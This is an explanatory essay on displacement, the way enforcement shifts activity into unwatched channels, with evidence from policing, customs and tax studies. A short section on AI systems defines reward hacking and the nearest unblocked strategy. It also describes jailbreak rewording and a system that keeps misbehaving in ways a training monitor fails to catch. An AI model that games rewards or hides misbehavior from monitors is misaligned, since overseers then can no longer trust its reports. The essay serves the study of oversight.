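# How enforcement moves activity into unmonitored channels

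## What displacement is and how it differs from deterrence and concealment

Displacement is the shift of an activity from one route to another because someone has begun to watch, block or punish it on the first. The idea comes from criminology, where critics of locks, cameras and extra patrols have long objected that these measures only move crime elsewhere. Displacement also occurs in finance, tax and office computing. It also matters to developers of artificial intelligence, who monitor their systems and penalize or block unwanted behavior.

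Suppose the staff of an office upload about 100 files a week to a public file-sharing site. The IT department blocks the site, and the following week its log shows no uploads. Any of four explanations could produce that same log. The staff may have stopped sharing files with outsiders. They may have switched to another service. They may still be using the same site in a form that the log doesn't capture. Or the uploads may all have come from one project that happened to end that week, in which case the block had nothing to do with the change.

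A channel is any route by which the staff can send a file out, such as the site, a rival service or private email. In other settings, it may be a payment method, a messaging app or a network connection. Enforcement pressure is anything that makes a channel harder to use or raises the expected penalty for using it, including inspections, fines, outright blocks and, for an AI system, a penalty in training. A channel is unmonitored if the enforcer rarely or never detects the activity there, as would be true of employees' own phones for the IT department.

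Deterrence occurs when enforcement reduces total activity across all channels. Displacement occurs when enforcement in one channel increases activity in another. Concealment occurs when the same activity continues in a form that the monitor detects less often, and it doesn't require a change of channel. The three can happen together. If a service blocks a type of upload that it had been logging 100 times a week, 40 of those uploads might stop, 45 might move to a rival service and 15 might continue undetected in disguise. The service's log would then show a fall of 100, although the block had reduced total uploads by only 40.

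How many people move depends partly on how hard it is to find, set up and learn an alternative, which is called the switching cost. Employees who turn to software, devices or accounts their employer has not approved are using shadow IT, or shadow AI if the tool is an AI system. Firms do something similar through regulatory arbitrage, restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule, or none, applies to it.

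Enforcement can also reduce activity that it does not reach. Suppose the staff, unsure how much the IT department can see, start sending fewer files by private email as well. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), proposed the name "diffusion of benefits" for this opposite of displacement, which earlier researchers had called a halo, a bonus or a multiplier effect. In one of their examples, a university library installed an electronic security system that could not detect the theft of audiovisual cassettes. Cassette thefts still fell as markedly as book thefts, apparently because library users did not know the system's limits. Clarke and Weisburd reserve "deterrence" for the fear of arrest and use "discouragement" when a crime now takes more effort than it is worth. Deterrence in the wider sense, meaning any fall in the total that enforcement causes, includes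 both.

### Six kinds of displacement

Thomas Reppetto brought the term "displacement" into criminology in a 1976 article that distinguished five kinds. Andresen's encyclopedia entry *Displacement* (2010) lists them as territorial, temporal, tactical, target and functional. Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth, perpetrator displacement, in 1990. Four of the examples below come from *Displacement* (1994), a review of 55 studies by Hesseling, a researcher at the Dutch Ministry of Justice. The pickpocket example comes from *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a short paper by the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), and the drug dealer is a stock example.

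| What changes | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Temporal | After Detroit put juveniles under a night curfew, the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13 to 22 percent. |
| Place | Territorial or spatial | After cameras went into four London Underground stations, some thefts and robberies moved to stations without them. |
| Method | Tactical | After London post offices put security screens on their counters, more robbers tried firearms threats at the screen, and more attempts failed. |
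| Target | Target | After England required steering locks on new cars, the risk of theft for older cars almost doubled. |
| Type of offense | Functional | Police patrol busy places, and pickpockets take up shoplifting. |
| Offender | Perpetrator | Police arrest a drug dealer, and another dealer takes over the customers. |

Not everyone counts perpetrator displacement as displacement. Guerette (2009) calls it replacement in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, arguing that displacement should mean a change offenders make so that they can keep offending. The choice of term makes little difference when counting total crime, because the drugs are still being sold.

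The overlap between tactical displacement and concealment matters more, because enforcers have to look somewhere else to find displaced activity but look better in the same place to find concealed activity. Hesseling describes drug dealers in two Amsterdam streets who responded to a police effort by using disguises and foreign languages to avoid recognition. He classes this as tactical displacement, but under the terms set out above it is concealment. The dealers also changed their hours and locations, which is displacement in the plain sense.

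Reppetto never fully defined displacement, as Barnes points out in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, and later researchers picked definitions to suit their data. A definition must specify whether the person who met the obstacle has to commit the new offense, or whether it also counts when a burglar hears of an arrest nearby and chooses another neighborhood. It must also specify how soon the new offense has to follow. Bennett and Wright's study of burglars counted only offenses on the same day. At the other extreme, Barnes is willing to call it "generational" displacement when young criminals rob convenience stores because security technology put bank burglary out of reach years earlier. Depending on the definition, displacement can appear impossible, inevitable or somewhere in between.

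Researchers also disagree about motive. Bennett held that nobody can tell a deterred offender from a displaced one without knowing what the offender was thinking at the time. That test may suit burglars, whom researchers can interview, but it is of little use for a company with thousands of employees and even less for software. The definition by channels leaves out motive and requires that the activity rise in one channel because of enforcement in another, whoever or whatever carries it out.

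### Why "displaced" is a causal claim

Saying that the office's block displaced uploads to the rival service means that the service would have received fewer of them without the block. Supporting that claim requires a count of uploads to the rival service and an estimate of what the count would have been without the block. The IT department has neither figure, only a log of the one channel it closed.

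A rise elsewhere can have many causes, and Hesseling lists changes in the offender population, new opportunities for crime and the general trend in crime rates. Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) examines a scheme that began in March 1975 in Nepean, a township near Ottawa, in which residents engraved an identification number on their valuables and put warning decals on their doors. Over the next 18 months burglars broke into none of the participating homes, while the other homes suffered 34 burglaries. This comparison is misleading as evidence of displacement, because the households that joined were already safer before the scheme, averaging 1.65 burglaries per 1,000 dwellings per quarter against 3.64 for those that stayed out. Burglary in the area had also been rising for two years. Gabor therefore projected the earlier trend forward to get an expected rate, and followed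 each group separately over time. Gabor still found a statistically significant sign of a shift toward unprotected homes, but grants that chance may have distorted the figures because there were so few burglaries.

The examples in the table need the same care. In Detroit, the afternoon share of crime could have risen without any increase in afternoon offenses, but only if crime at other hours had fallen enough to reduce total crime by about two fifths. On the London Underground, the 1980 study that Hesseling cites found that some thefts and robberies moved to stations without cameras, but a 1979 study that Clarke and Weisburd cite found that these crimes also fell at nearby stations.

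Activity outside the watched channel is often harder to count than activity inside it. Andresen imagines nine neighborhoods arranged in a square. The middle one has ten crimes in a given period and the other eight have five each. Police halve the crime in the middle neighborhood, but the other five crimes move to five different neighborhoods, one to each. Total crime is unchanged, but a statistical test would probably miss the displacement because a rise from five to six is well within ordinary fluctuation. Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, argued that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, "even total displacement would be undetectable".

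It is also possible to see displacement where none has occurred. Gabor describes "spurious displacement", in which the authorities respond to a fall in one offense by enforcing the law more strictly against other offenses. Recorded crime then rises for those offenses even though offenders have not changed their behavior. If the IT department in the invented office started logging the rival service on the day of the block, it might find uploads that had been going on for years.

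### Partial, full and more than full

Suppose that enforcement removes 100 offenses, or 100 uploads, from the watched channel.

- Partial displacement: 100 fewer there, 50 more elsewhere, so 100 − 50 = 50 fewer in total.
- Full displacement: 100 fewer there, 100 more elsewhere, so 100 − 100 = 0.
- More-than-full displacement: 100 fewer there, 130 more elsewhere, so 100 − 130 = −30, a total that is 30 higher than before.

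Most policing studies find partial displacement or none. More-than-full displacement means that enforcement increased the activity it was meant to reduce. Barnes suggests this might happen when each new obstacle requires only a small adjustment, because offenders can then learn new methods at their own pace and end up knowing more of them than they did at the start.

The subtraction depends on whether enforcement caused the changes being counted. Hesseling cites a police campaign in the District of Columbia after which reported offenses fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. If the campaign caused the whole suburban rise, it displaced 45 percent of the offenses it removed from the city, but the researchers who studied it concluded that it had displaced none.

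Counting displaced crimes also doesn't show how much harm remains. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when it leaves things better than before and malign when it makes them worse. It is benign when a robber takes up petty theft instead or, in Guerette's guide, when a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one. Andresen's example of malign displacement is a car thief who turns to armed robbery. Some cases fall in between, as when a burglar breaks into the house next door instead and does the same harm to a different victim. By this standard, even full displacement can be worthwhile if it reduces harm.

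Displacement does further harm when nobody monitors the new channel. EUCPN notes that displaced crime may fall outside the district, or the focus, of the police department that handled the original problem. In the office, the old site kept a record of who had sent what. If employees now send the same files through private accounts, they share as much as before, but the company can no longer trace a leak.

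### Terms for AI systems

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code, opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. Each action goes through a channel, and an agent with broad permissions can use many channels.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train such a system. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The score may not measure what the developers wanted. Reward hacking means getting the reward in training, or the score in a test, without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent earns full marks for a program that does not work.

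A monitor is a person or program that examines what an AI system does, or the reasoning it writes out, and flags misbehavior. A training monitor is one whose verdicts change what the system is rewarded for, which makes those verdicts a form of enforcement pressure. An independent monitor plays no part in training or in choosing which version of a model to keep. Developers need an independent monitor because when a training monitor reports less misbehavior, the system may be misbehaving less, or it may be misbehaving in ways that the training monitor doesn't catch. The IT department needs a count from outside its own log for the same reason.

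A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where developers let an agent work so that its mistakes or misbehavior do not reach other systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. With jailbreaks, the pressure falls on the user, who may give up after a refusal, reword the request or take it to a different model.

Boundary-based control means keeping an AI agent safe by limiting and monitoring what it can reach, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A sandbox is one example. The office's block works on the same principle, because it closed a site without changing the staff's reasons for sending files. Such a block tends to lead to what is known in AI safety research as the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like the forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. For the office staff, that is the rival file-sharing service.

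## When enforcement makes people switch and when it makes them stop

Whether people who run into enforcement stop or switch depends largely on how much the alternative costs to set up and how much money they would lose by stopping. Yang (2008, *Can Enforcement Backfire?*) included both amounts in a short model of customs evasion and tested it on Philippine import records. Customs and tax offices are good places to look for displacement because they record every declaration, including those they rarely check.

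### A model with two ways to evade

Suppose an importer owes duty of T and evades a share s of it, which saves Ts. Evasion has a fixed cost, F, which the importer pays to get started, for example by setting up a front company or finding a cooperative supplier. It also has a variable cost, which covers expected penalties, bribes and extra handling. Yang assumes that this cost rises with the square of the share evaded, because the authorities may put more effort into catching large evaders than small ones. The importer's net gain is then

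Ts − as² − F

where a is larger for a riskier or more cumbersome method. Enforcement against a method raises its a.

As the share s rises, the duty saved grows at a rate of T and the variable cost grows at a rate of 2as. The importer gains most where the two rates are equal, at s = T/(2a). The duty saved is then T²/(2a) and the variable cost is T²/(4a), which leaves a gain of T²/(4a) − F.

An importer with two methods to choose from picks the one with the larger gain. Let method 2 be expensive to set up but cheap to run, so that F₂ is higher than F₁ and a₂ is lower than a₁. Method 2 pays better when

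T²/(4a₂) − F₂ > T²/(4a₁) − F₁

which is the same as

T > 2√[a₁a₂(F₂ − F₁)/(a₁ − a₂)].

The duty at stake, T, is the only feature of the importer that affects the condition. Only a firm with a large enough duty bill can recover the fixed cost of method 2.

In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, method 1 has a = 100 and no fixed cost, while method 2 has a = 80 and a fixed cost of 10. The customs service then cracks down on method 1 only, which raises that method's a to 150.

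| Duty at stake (T) | Before the crackdown | After the crackdown | Change in duty evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Method 1, share 0.175 | Method 1, share about 0.117 | Down 2.0 |
| 100 | Method 1, share 0.50 | Method 2, share 0.625 | Up 12.5 |
| 150 | Method 2, share 0.94 | Method 2, share 0.94 | None |

Before the crackdown, the importer with 100 at stake gains 25 from method 1 and would gain 21.25 from method 2. The crackdown cuts the gain from method 1 to about 16.7, so the importer switches. Method 2 has a lower variable cost than method 1 had before the crackdown, so the importer now evades more than it did then. The importer with 35 at stake would lose money on method 2, because the fixed cost of 10 is more than the method could save it. It stays with method 1 and evades less.

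With these numbers, the crackdown deters small importers, makes those with duties between about 83 and 126 switch to method 2, and doesn't affect those above about 126, who were already using it. It also loses money unless there are many small importers, since more than six with 35 at stake are needed to make up for one with 100. The fixed cost discourages switching only if each importer has to pay it separately, and AI agents that can share what one of them has set up may not have to.

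A harsh crackdown can leave more evasion than a mild one. As the customs service raises method 1's a from 100 to 117, the share evaded by the importer with 100 at stake falls to about 0.43. At a = 118, method 2 becomes the better choice for the importer, and the share jumps to 0.625.

Switching doesn't always increase evasion, however. If method 2 had no fixed cost and an a of 120, every importer would switch after the crackdown, and the one with 100 at stake would evade a share of 0.42, less than the original 0.50 but more than the 0.33 it would have evaded with no alternative. Evasion rises after a switch only if the new method is cheaper to run than the old one was before the crackdown. In that case, something must have kept importers from using the new method earlier, and in Yang's model it is the fixed cost. The model assumes that the amount each firm imports is fixed. Yang reports that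 evasion can still rise or fall in a fuller version where firms can change how much they import.

### Customs inspections in the Philippines

In the late 1980s the Philippine government began paying private firms to inspect imports before the goods left the country of origin. The inspectors checked each shipment's value and tariff category, which made it harder for an importer to understate the duty owed. Between November 1989 and February 1992 the inspection requirement applied to imports from Brunei, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, and some importers kept their declarations under that limit to avoid inspection. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, both times without warning.

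Importers could also avoid inspection through the Philippines' export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials free of duty and without inspection. People Yang spoke to locally said that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. The zones resemble method 2 in the model. Access was expensive because the government admitted only authorized firms, but a firm with access could bring in goods at little further cost or risk. Small shipments resemble method 1, since they took little setting up but required extra packing and paperwork every time.

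Yang compared imports from the nine inspected origins with imports from everywhere else, before the first cut and after the second. Anything that affected all imports alike, such as a change in customs officers' pay, should cancel out in the comparison.

| Share of imports by value | Inspected origins, before and after | Other origins, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% to 3.7% | 1.9% to 1.9% |
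| Shipments declared below $500 | 0.3% to 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.1% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% to 9.1% | 5.2% to 5.7% |

Using regressions that weight the data somewhat differently, Yang estimates that the reform reduced targeted shipments by the equivalent of 1.7 percent of imports from the inspected origins and increased zone shipments by the equivalent of 2.7 percent of those imports. Importers seem to have moved in steps. The share of goods declared at between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply after the May cut, then fell just as sharply when the November cut brought that range under inspection too. Hardly any importers moved below $500.

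Together, the three categories grew by 1.0 percent of imports, with a standard error of 1.3, so Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total avoidance stayed the same. This is limited evidence of no change, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. The evidence for a shift to the zones is much stronger than the evidence that this shift cancelled the reform's whole effect.

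Products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes shifted to the zones more, as the model also predicts. For a product group of about average size, such as paper, a tariff 10 points higher was associated with an additional shift of 1.6 percent of the group's imports. This helps rule out the possibility that importers only wanted to avoid inspection delays, since a higher tariff doesn't make a delay more costly. But Yang had no data on individual importers and used the total import volume of each product instead, so the study tests the contrast between small and large firms only indirectly.

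The reform lost money. Yang estimates that up to February 1992 it brought in $21.9 million in additional duty on small shipments, while inspecting them cost $28.0 million, so the government would have lost about $6 million even if no importer had switched. Each inspection cost at least $225, but at the average tariff of 17.8 percent, the duty on a $500 shipment was only $89. The shift to the zones cost the government another $33.3 million in duty, and after some savings on inspection fees the net loss was $36.8 million.

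### A switch that costs almost nothing

A firm that has understated its revenue on a tax return can offset a correction by reporting higher costs on the same form. This is much easier than getting into a processing zone, as an importer had to do before using one. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to check revenue but had no easy way to check costs.

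In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices to companies whose declared revenue for 2008, 2009 or 2010 was lower than the total calculated from other sources, including customers' purchase records and credit card sales. Each notice asked for a corrected return. Those years were over, so a firm could change what it reported but not what it had sold or spent.

Most firms did not respond to the notices, and between 11 and 19 percent filed a correction, depending on the round. Some notices never arrived, and the authority had not delivered any by hand, which Ecuadorian law required before it could prosecute a firm for ignoring one. The notices carried no credible threat, so for most recipients they neither deterred activity nor displaced it.

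The firms that did raise their declared revenue closed more of the gap between their figure and the tax authority's when the notice stated the authority's figure. They closed 93 cents of every dollar of the gap after the notices for 2009 and 2010, which stated it, but only 36 cents after the notices for 2008, which did not. In all three rounds, firms also raised their reported costs by an average of 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed.

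The notices raised about $2 million in tax. Carrillo and colleagues calculate that the notices would have raised $193 million if every firm in the 2009 and 2010 rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else. Most of the shortfall is due to the firms that ignored the notice. The firms that filed corrections could together have added about $23 million, but they also reported higher costs, which offset most of that.

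Some of the added costs were probably real. In the paper's model, the authority is more suspicious of firms with low reported profit rates, so a firm that hides revenue has a reason to leave out genuine costs too. Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Of the firms that received notices, 28 percent had originally declared no revenue, and the line that firms raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were likely fake, though without full audits neither they nor the authority could say how much.

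Firms offset their corrections to about the same degree whether the gap was small or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yang's model predicts this when the fixed cost is close to zero, because the amount at stake then doesn't determine who switches.

Full audits seem to have a different effect. In *Tax enforcement and firm performance*, Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues (2025) compared audited firms in Finland with similar unaudited firms. The audited firms' reported profits rose at once and stayed higher. Their revenue and labor costs both rose, but unlike in Ecuador, the higher costs did not cancel out the added revenue. An auditor can examine costs as well as revenue, so a firm has less room to offset higher reported revenue by claiming higher costs. However, Finland and Ecuador differ in many other ways, including how likely a firm is to face consequences for ignoring the tax office.

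### Price and quantity at the border

The tax on a shipment depends on its declared price, its declared quantity and the category of goods. If the duty is 25 percent and value-added tax (VAT) of 18 percent applies to the price including duty, the combined rate is 47.5 percent. The tax on a thousand items at $10 each is then $4,750. Declaring either half the quantity or half the price halves the tax, so if a control covers only one of them, importers can switch to misstating the other. One study examines a reform that made the price harder to misstate, and another examines new equipment that made the quantity harder to misstate.

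The price reform came with membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Countries that join must follow its Customs Valuation Agreement, under which customs officers generally have to accept the price on the exporter's invoice. The rule is meant to stop officers from setting values too high, which would raise the effective tariff. It also removes the discretion a corrupt officer could use to record too low a price in return for a bribe. Javorcik and Narciso examined 15 countries that joined between 1996 and 2008 in *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*.

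Javorcik and Narciso compared two records of the same trade. If Germany records a higher price for an export than Albania records for the matching import, there is a gap. Gaps have many innocent causes, but these should not become more common as the tariff rises, so a gap that widens with the tariff suggests evasion. The study used exports from Germany, France and the United States, and looked only at goods without a standard market price, because a customs officer can more plausibly undervalue those.

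Before a country joined, a tariff 10 percentage points higher went with a price gap 6.5 percent larger. After it joined, that link disappeared. The quantity gap had no such link to tariffs before accession, but afterwards a tariff 10 points higher went with a quantity gap 10.7 percent larger. There is also weaker evidence that more importers declared their goods as a similar product with a lower tariff. The gap in the total value of trade rose with the tariff before accession, and Javorcik and Narciso detected no change in that relationship afterwards.

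Joining the WTO changes many things at once, but Ecuador's case helps separate the effect of the valuation rules from the rest. Ecuador joined in January 1996 but had five years before it had to apply those rules. Prices there showed signs of evasion through 2000 and stopped showing them in 2001, which suggests that the valuation rules caused the change, rather than membership in general.

Uganda tightened its control of quantities instead. In 2018 it installed cargo scanners at Busia and Malaba, two crossings on its border with Kenya, at a cost of about €1.5 million each. A scanner can show whether a truck holds more goods than its papers list, or different goods, but not what the importer paid for them. *You Can't Tax What You Can't See* (Davies, McNabb and Palanský, 2024) uses customs records from July 2016 to June 2021 to compare the two crossings with Uganda's other entry points.

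For taxed products, declared quantities rose by 38.8 percent relative to the other entry points, and declared prices per unit fell by 49.2 percent. The tax collected on these products fell by 9.8 percent. This would be more-than-full displacement, as defined earlier. Davies and colleagues suggest that low declared prices spread to goods that importers had previously declared honestly. A firm that starts to declare a low price for some of its goods has to declare the same price for the rest, or the difference will attract attention. Low declarations by one firm also make similar declarations by its competitors look normal.

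The effect differed among importers roughly as Yang's model would predict. Firms that imported in 31 to 45 of the 60 months paid 64.4 percent more tax after the scanners arrived, while firms that imported in 46 months or more paid 21.4 percent less. *How firms find new ways to evade taxes*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, which funded the research, describes the first group as mid-sized firms and the second as more likely to include parts of multinational companies. A multinational that buys from its own subsidiary can more easily get an invoice with a low price, so it may already have paid most of the fixed cost. The tax paid by the least frequent importers did not clearly change, but the quantities they declared fell by about a quarter. Davies and colleagues think the scanners may have driven some of them out of the market.

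The 9.8 percent loss, estimated from an analysis of individual products, is less certain than the shift from quantity to price. When Davies and colleagues added up the tax collected at each entry point, they found a small increase that could have been due to chance. Only two crossings received scanners, so the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that affected those two crossings after mid-2018. The period includes the first year of the pandemic, which may have affected trucks at land borders differently from cargo at the airport.

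### Rewarding the part of a job that can be measured

Well before these studies, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) described this problem in the workplace. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Teachers have limited time and attention, so a bonus for test scores may raise the scores at the expense of what the tests miss.

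A simplified version of their result, which leaves out measurement error and the teacher's dislike of risk, shows how large the bonus should be. Let an extra unit of effort on tested skills be worth B₁ to the school, and an extra unit on untested skills B₂. Let k be the amount of effort that each additional unit on tested skills takes away from untested ones. The best bonus per unit of tested effort is

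B₁ − kB₂.

If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be 6, although the tested work is worth 10. If B₂ is 20, the bonus should be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, in a related case where the unmeasured work is indispensable and competes directly with the measured work for the worker's attention. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which they consider realistic for teachers.

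Ecuador's tax authority was in a similar position to the school. It wanted honest figures for both revenue and costs, but it could easily check only revenue. Its notices led firms to report more accurate revenue figures and less believable cost figures. Carrillo and colleagues draw this connection, and Yang mentions it in a footnote. The inspections in the Philippines and the scanners in Uganda are similar, because each targeted something the government could observe but left a close substitute it could not observe.

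The value of k determines whether there is any displacement. If two kinds of evasion don't compete, k is zero, and enforcement against one has no effect on the other. If they support each other, k is negative, and enforcement against one reduces both, which is a diffusion of benefits. For example, if a single corrupt officer helps importers understate both prices and quantities, the government could reduce both kinds of evasion by replacing the officer. In all four studies, the two kinds of evasion were substitutes.

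Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that an employer who can't reward the unmeasured task can restrict activities that compete with it. They observe that firms rely most on rules and prohibitions where performance is hard to assess. Carrillo and colleagues suggest a similar approach to tax, letting firms deduct only costs that the authority can easily verify. IGC recommends that customs officers in Uganda compare declared prices with international market prices.

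### Evidence from traces

No researcher in these studies directly observed tax evasion. Yang saw more goods going to the processing zones and inferred that importers were avoiding duty, but some of those shipments were legal. A manufacturer that had evaded duty on its raw materials could move its factory into a zone and become exempt. The government would lose the same revenue, but the firm would no longer be breaking the law.

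Comparing two countries' trade records is difficult because goods that leave Germany in December may not reach their destination until January, and import values include freight and insurance while export values don't. A shortfall in recorded quantities also doesn't show whether an importer declared too little or smuggled goods past customs altogether. In Uganda, the weakest records are for untaxed imports. *How Clean is Customs Data?* (Mayega, Waiswa and Nabuyondo, 2024) found increased misdeclaration and misclassification among tax-exempt imports, as well as inconsistencies between customs data and importers' tax returns. This matters for the scanner study, which reports that the declared value of untaxed imports fell by 89.4 percent and treats the fall as a sign that importers had been passing off taxed goods as untaxed ones. The problems overlap only partly with the scanner study's data,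 because Mayega and colleagues found the worst of them in simplified customs procedures and among exempt organizations, and the scanner study leaves out imports by governments and charities.

Goods that crossed the border without passing through customs are missing from both the Philippine and the Ugandan records, so Yang regards the measured displacement as an underestimate. Missing records can also make displacement look like deterrence. The customs data would look the same whether the small Ugandan importers who declared less after the scanners arrived had cut their imports or were still bringing in the same goods by another road.

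Only the Ecuadorian study shows the same firm giving up one kind of misreporting and adopting another. The other three compare groups of shipments, products or importers and infer the switch from a fall in one place and a rise in another. Researchers assigned enforcement at random in an experiment in Chilean fish markets, but no government did so in these four studies, so each of their results depends on how well the comparison shows what would have happened without the enforcement.

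Yang, like Javorcik and Narciso, remarks that displacement is an unusual result, because earlier research, much of it on street crime, had found little of it. Importers are more likely to switch than most street criminals because, after a crackdown, they still have customers and suppliers and still owe duty on their next shipment.

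## Why policing studies usually find little displacement

Importers in the Philippines found another way to avoid duty when inspectors closed off the first, but offenders on city streets seem to do this much less often. Street crime is concentrated in a few places. In Bogotá, 2 percent of street segments (stretches between two intersections) accounted for all the murders from 2012 to 2015 and a quarter of all other reported crime. Many police forces therefore send extra patrols to the worst blocks, a practice known as hot spots policing. Researchers have often checked whether crime then rises on nearby blocks, and have usually found that it does not.

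### Target, buffer and control

The check requires crime counts from three areas. The target area gets the extra policing. The buffer is where displaced crime would most likely turn up, usually the surrounding blocks. The control area, often the rest of the city, gives an idea of what would have happened to crime anyway. In 2003 Bowers and Johnson combined the three counts into a single number, the weighted displacement quotient. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, used it to assess a police operation in Camden, New Jersey. If A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, and 0 and 1 stand for the periods before and during the operation, the quotient is

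(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

The numerator is the change in the buffer relative to the control area, and the denominator is the same change for the target.

Suppose that crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the target and rise from 50 to 60 in the buffer, while the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the quotient is −0.25. The target has 40 fewer crimes and the buffer has 10 more, so a quarter of the reduction was displaced. If crime in the control area had instead risen to 1,200, it would have grown at the same rate as crime in the buffer. The numerator would then be 60/1,200 − 50/1,000 = 0, and so would the quotient.

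The table keeps the target and control figures from the first version of the example and changes only the buffer.

| Buffer crimes | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 5 | 1.125 | Diffusion of benefits, larger than the fall in the target |
| 50 to 30 | 0.5 | Diffusion of benefits, smaller than the fall in the target |
| 50 to 50 | 0 | Neither diffusion nor displacement |
| 50 to 60 | −0.25 | Partial displacement |
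| 50 to 90 | −1 | Full displacement |
| 50 to 100 | −1.25 | More-than-full displacement, so the operation did more harm than good |

The quotient makes sense only if crime in the target fell relative to the control area. During seven weeks of extra patrols in Camden, violent crime rose by 7.7 percent in the target and 6.6 percent in the control area, and fell by 53.8 percent in the buffer. Because the target and control areas changed by such similar amounts, the denominator was almost zero and the quotient came out at −108.5. According to the table, that would mean extreme displacement, even though violent crime in the buffer had fallen. The counts were probably small too, since a 7.7 percent rise fits an increase from 13 violent crimes to 14 in the target.

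The result also depends on where the researchers draw the buffer. If it is too large, it takes in crimes unrelated to the operation, and if it is too small, displaced crimes end up in the control area's count, which hides the displacement and makes the operation look more successful than it was. Ratcliffe and Breen asked Camden officers how far an offender was likely to travel, and took account of barriers such as a river, marshes and a park.

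Compared with before the operation, violent, drug, vehicle and burglary offenses combined were 44 percent lower in the target area in the seven weeks after it ended, 24 percent lower in the buffer and 8 percent lower in the control area. The quotient was 0.69, which indicates diffusion. But Ratcliffe and Breen suspect that bored officers sometimes strayed out of the small target area, so the buffer may have received some extra policing too.

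### Three reviews

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 eligible studies. Sixteen had counts from before and after the policing for all three kinds of area, and Bowers and colleagues combined these in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect. Crime and disorder fell significantly in the target areas and did not increase significantly nearby, where diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement.

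Crime might still have moved farther than the next few blocks. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014) reviewed 43 studies of interventions in areas larger than hot spots. All were quasi-experiments, so the treated areas were not chosen at random. In the 20 studies they could combine, crime again fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. The evidence against large-scale displacement therefore extends to larger areas, although the evidence for diffusion is weaker there.

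*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of the three reviews. It covers 65 studies published up to 2017, 51 of them from the United States, with 78 tests of hot spots policing. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was smaller in randomized experiments but still statistically significant. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, they were more likely to find diffusion than displacement.

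In one of these studies, police in Kansas City searched for illegal guns in a single patrol beat. They seized 65 percent more guns than before, and gun crime in the beat fell by 49 percent. Gun crime did not rise significantly in any of the seven adjoining beats, and it fell significantly in two. When police in St. Louis focused on three drug-dealing locations, calls to the police shifted to surrounding addresses at one location but not at the other two. Some studies in the review, including a well-known patrol experiment in Minneapolis, did not measure displacement.

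The reviews differ in reliability. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which rates research reviews, has low confidence in the one by Bowers and colleagues and high confidence in an earlier hot spots review by Braga, Papachristos and Hureau (2014), *The Effects of Hot Spots Policing on Crime*. The main finding doesn't depend on the weaker review, though many studies appear in more than one review.

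### Why offenders might stay put

One explanation is that offenders know only a few places well. The criminologist John Eck, who reviewed 33 studies in 1993, concluded that offenders are least likely to switch to unfamiliar places, times, targets and methods, a pattern he called "familiarity decay". Burglars who work near home know which houses are empty during the day and how to get away. They would have to learn all this again a few miles away, which makes moving harder.

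Offenders may also stay where they are because the alternatives are worse. In Jersey City, Weisburd and colleagues designed a study to look for displacement after police targeted a drug market and an area of street prostitution. Disorder offenses fell significantly in the surrounding blocks as well, and the people the researchers interviewed tended to resist moving, partly because other offenders seemed to control the places where they might have gone. After a crackdown near a London park, women selling sex there told interviewers that some had stopped because the obvious alternative was too far away.

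Many offenses also have a motive that soon passes. The mayor's office in Bogotá estimated that 81 percent of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights, 12 percent were contract killings, and 5 percent resulted from violent robberies. If a patrol's arrival prevents a fight, the people involved are unlikely to go to another street to fight. Planned offenses can lapse too. In Bennett and Wright's interviews, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them, and some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

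Finally, offenders may think that enforcement reaches farther than it does, like the library users who didn't know that the security system couldn't detect cassettes. This could explain why violent crime in Camden was lower after the patrols ended. Compared with the weeks before the operation, it was down 23 percent in the target area and 35 percent in the buffer zone, but up 4 percent in the rest of the city. There were so few crimes, though, that the declines could also be due to chance.

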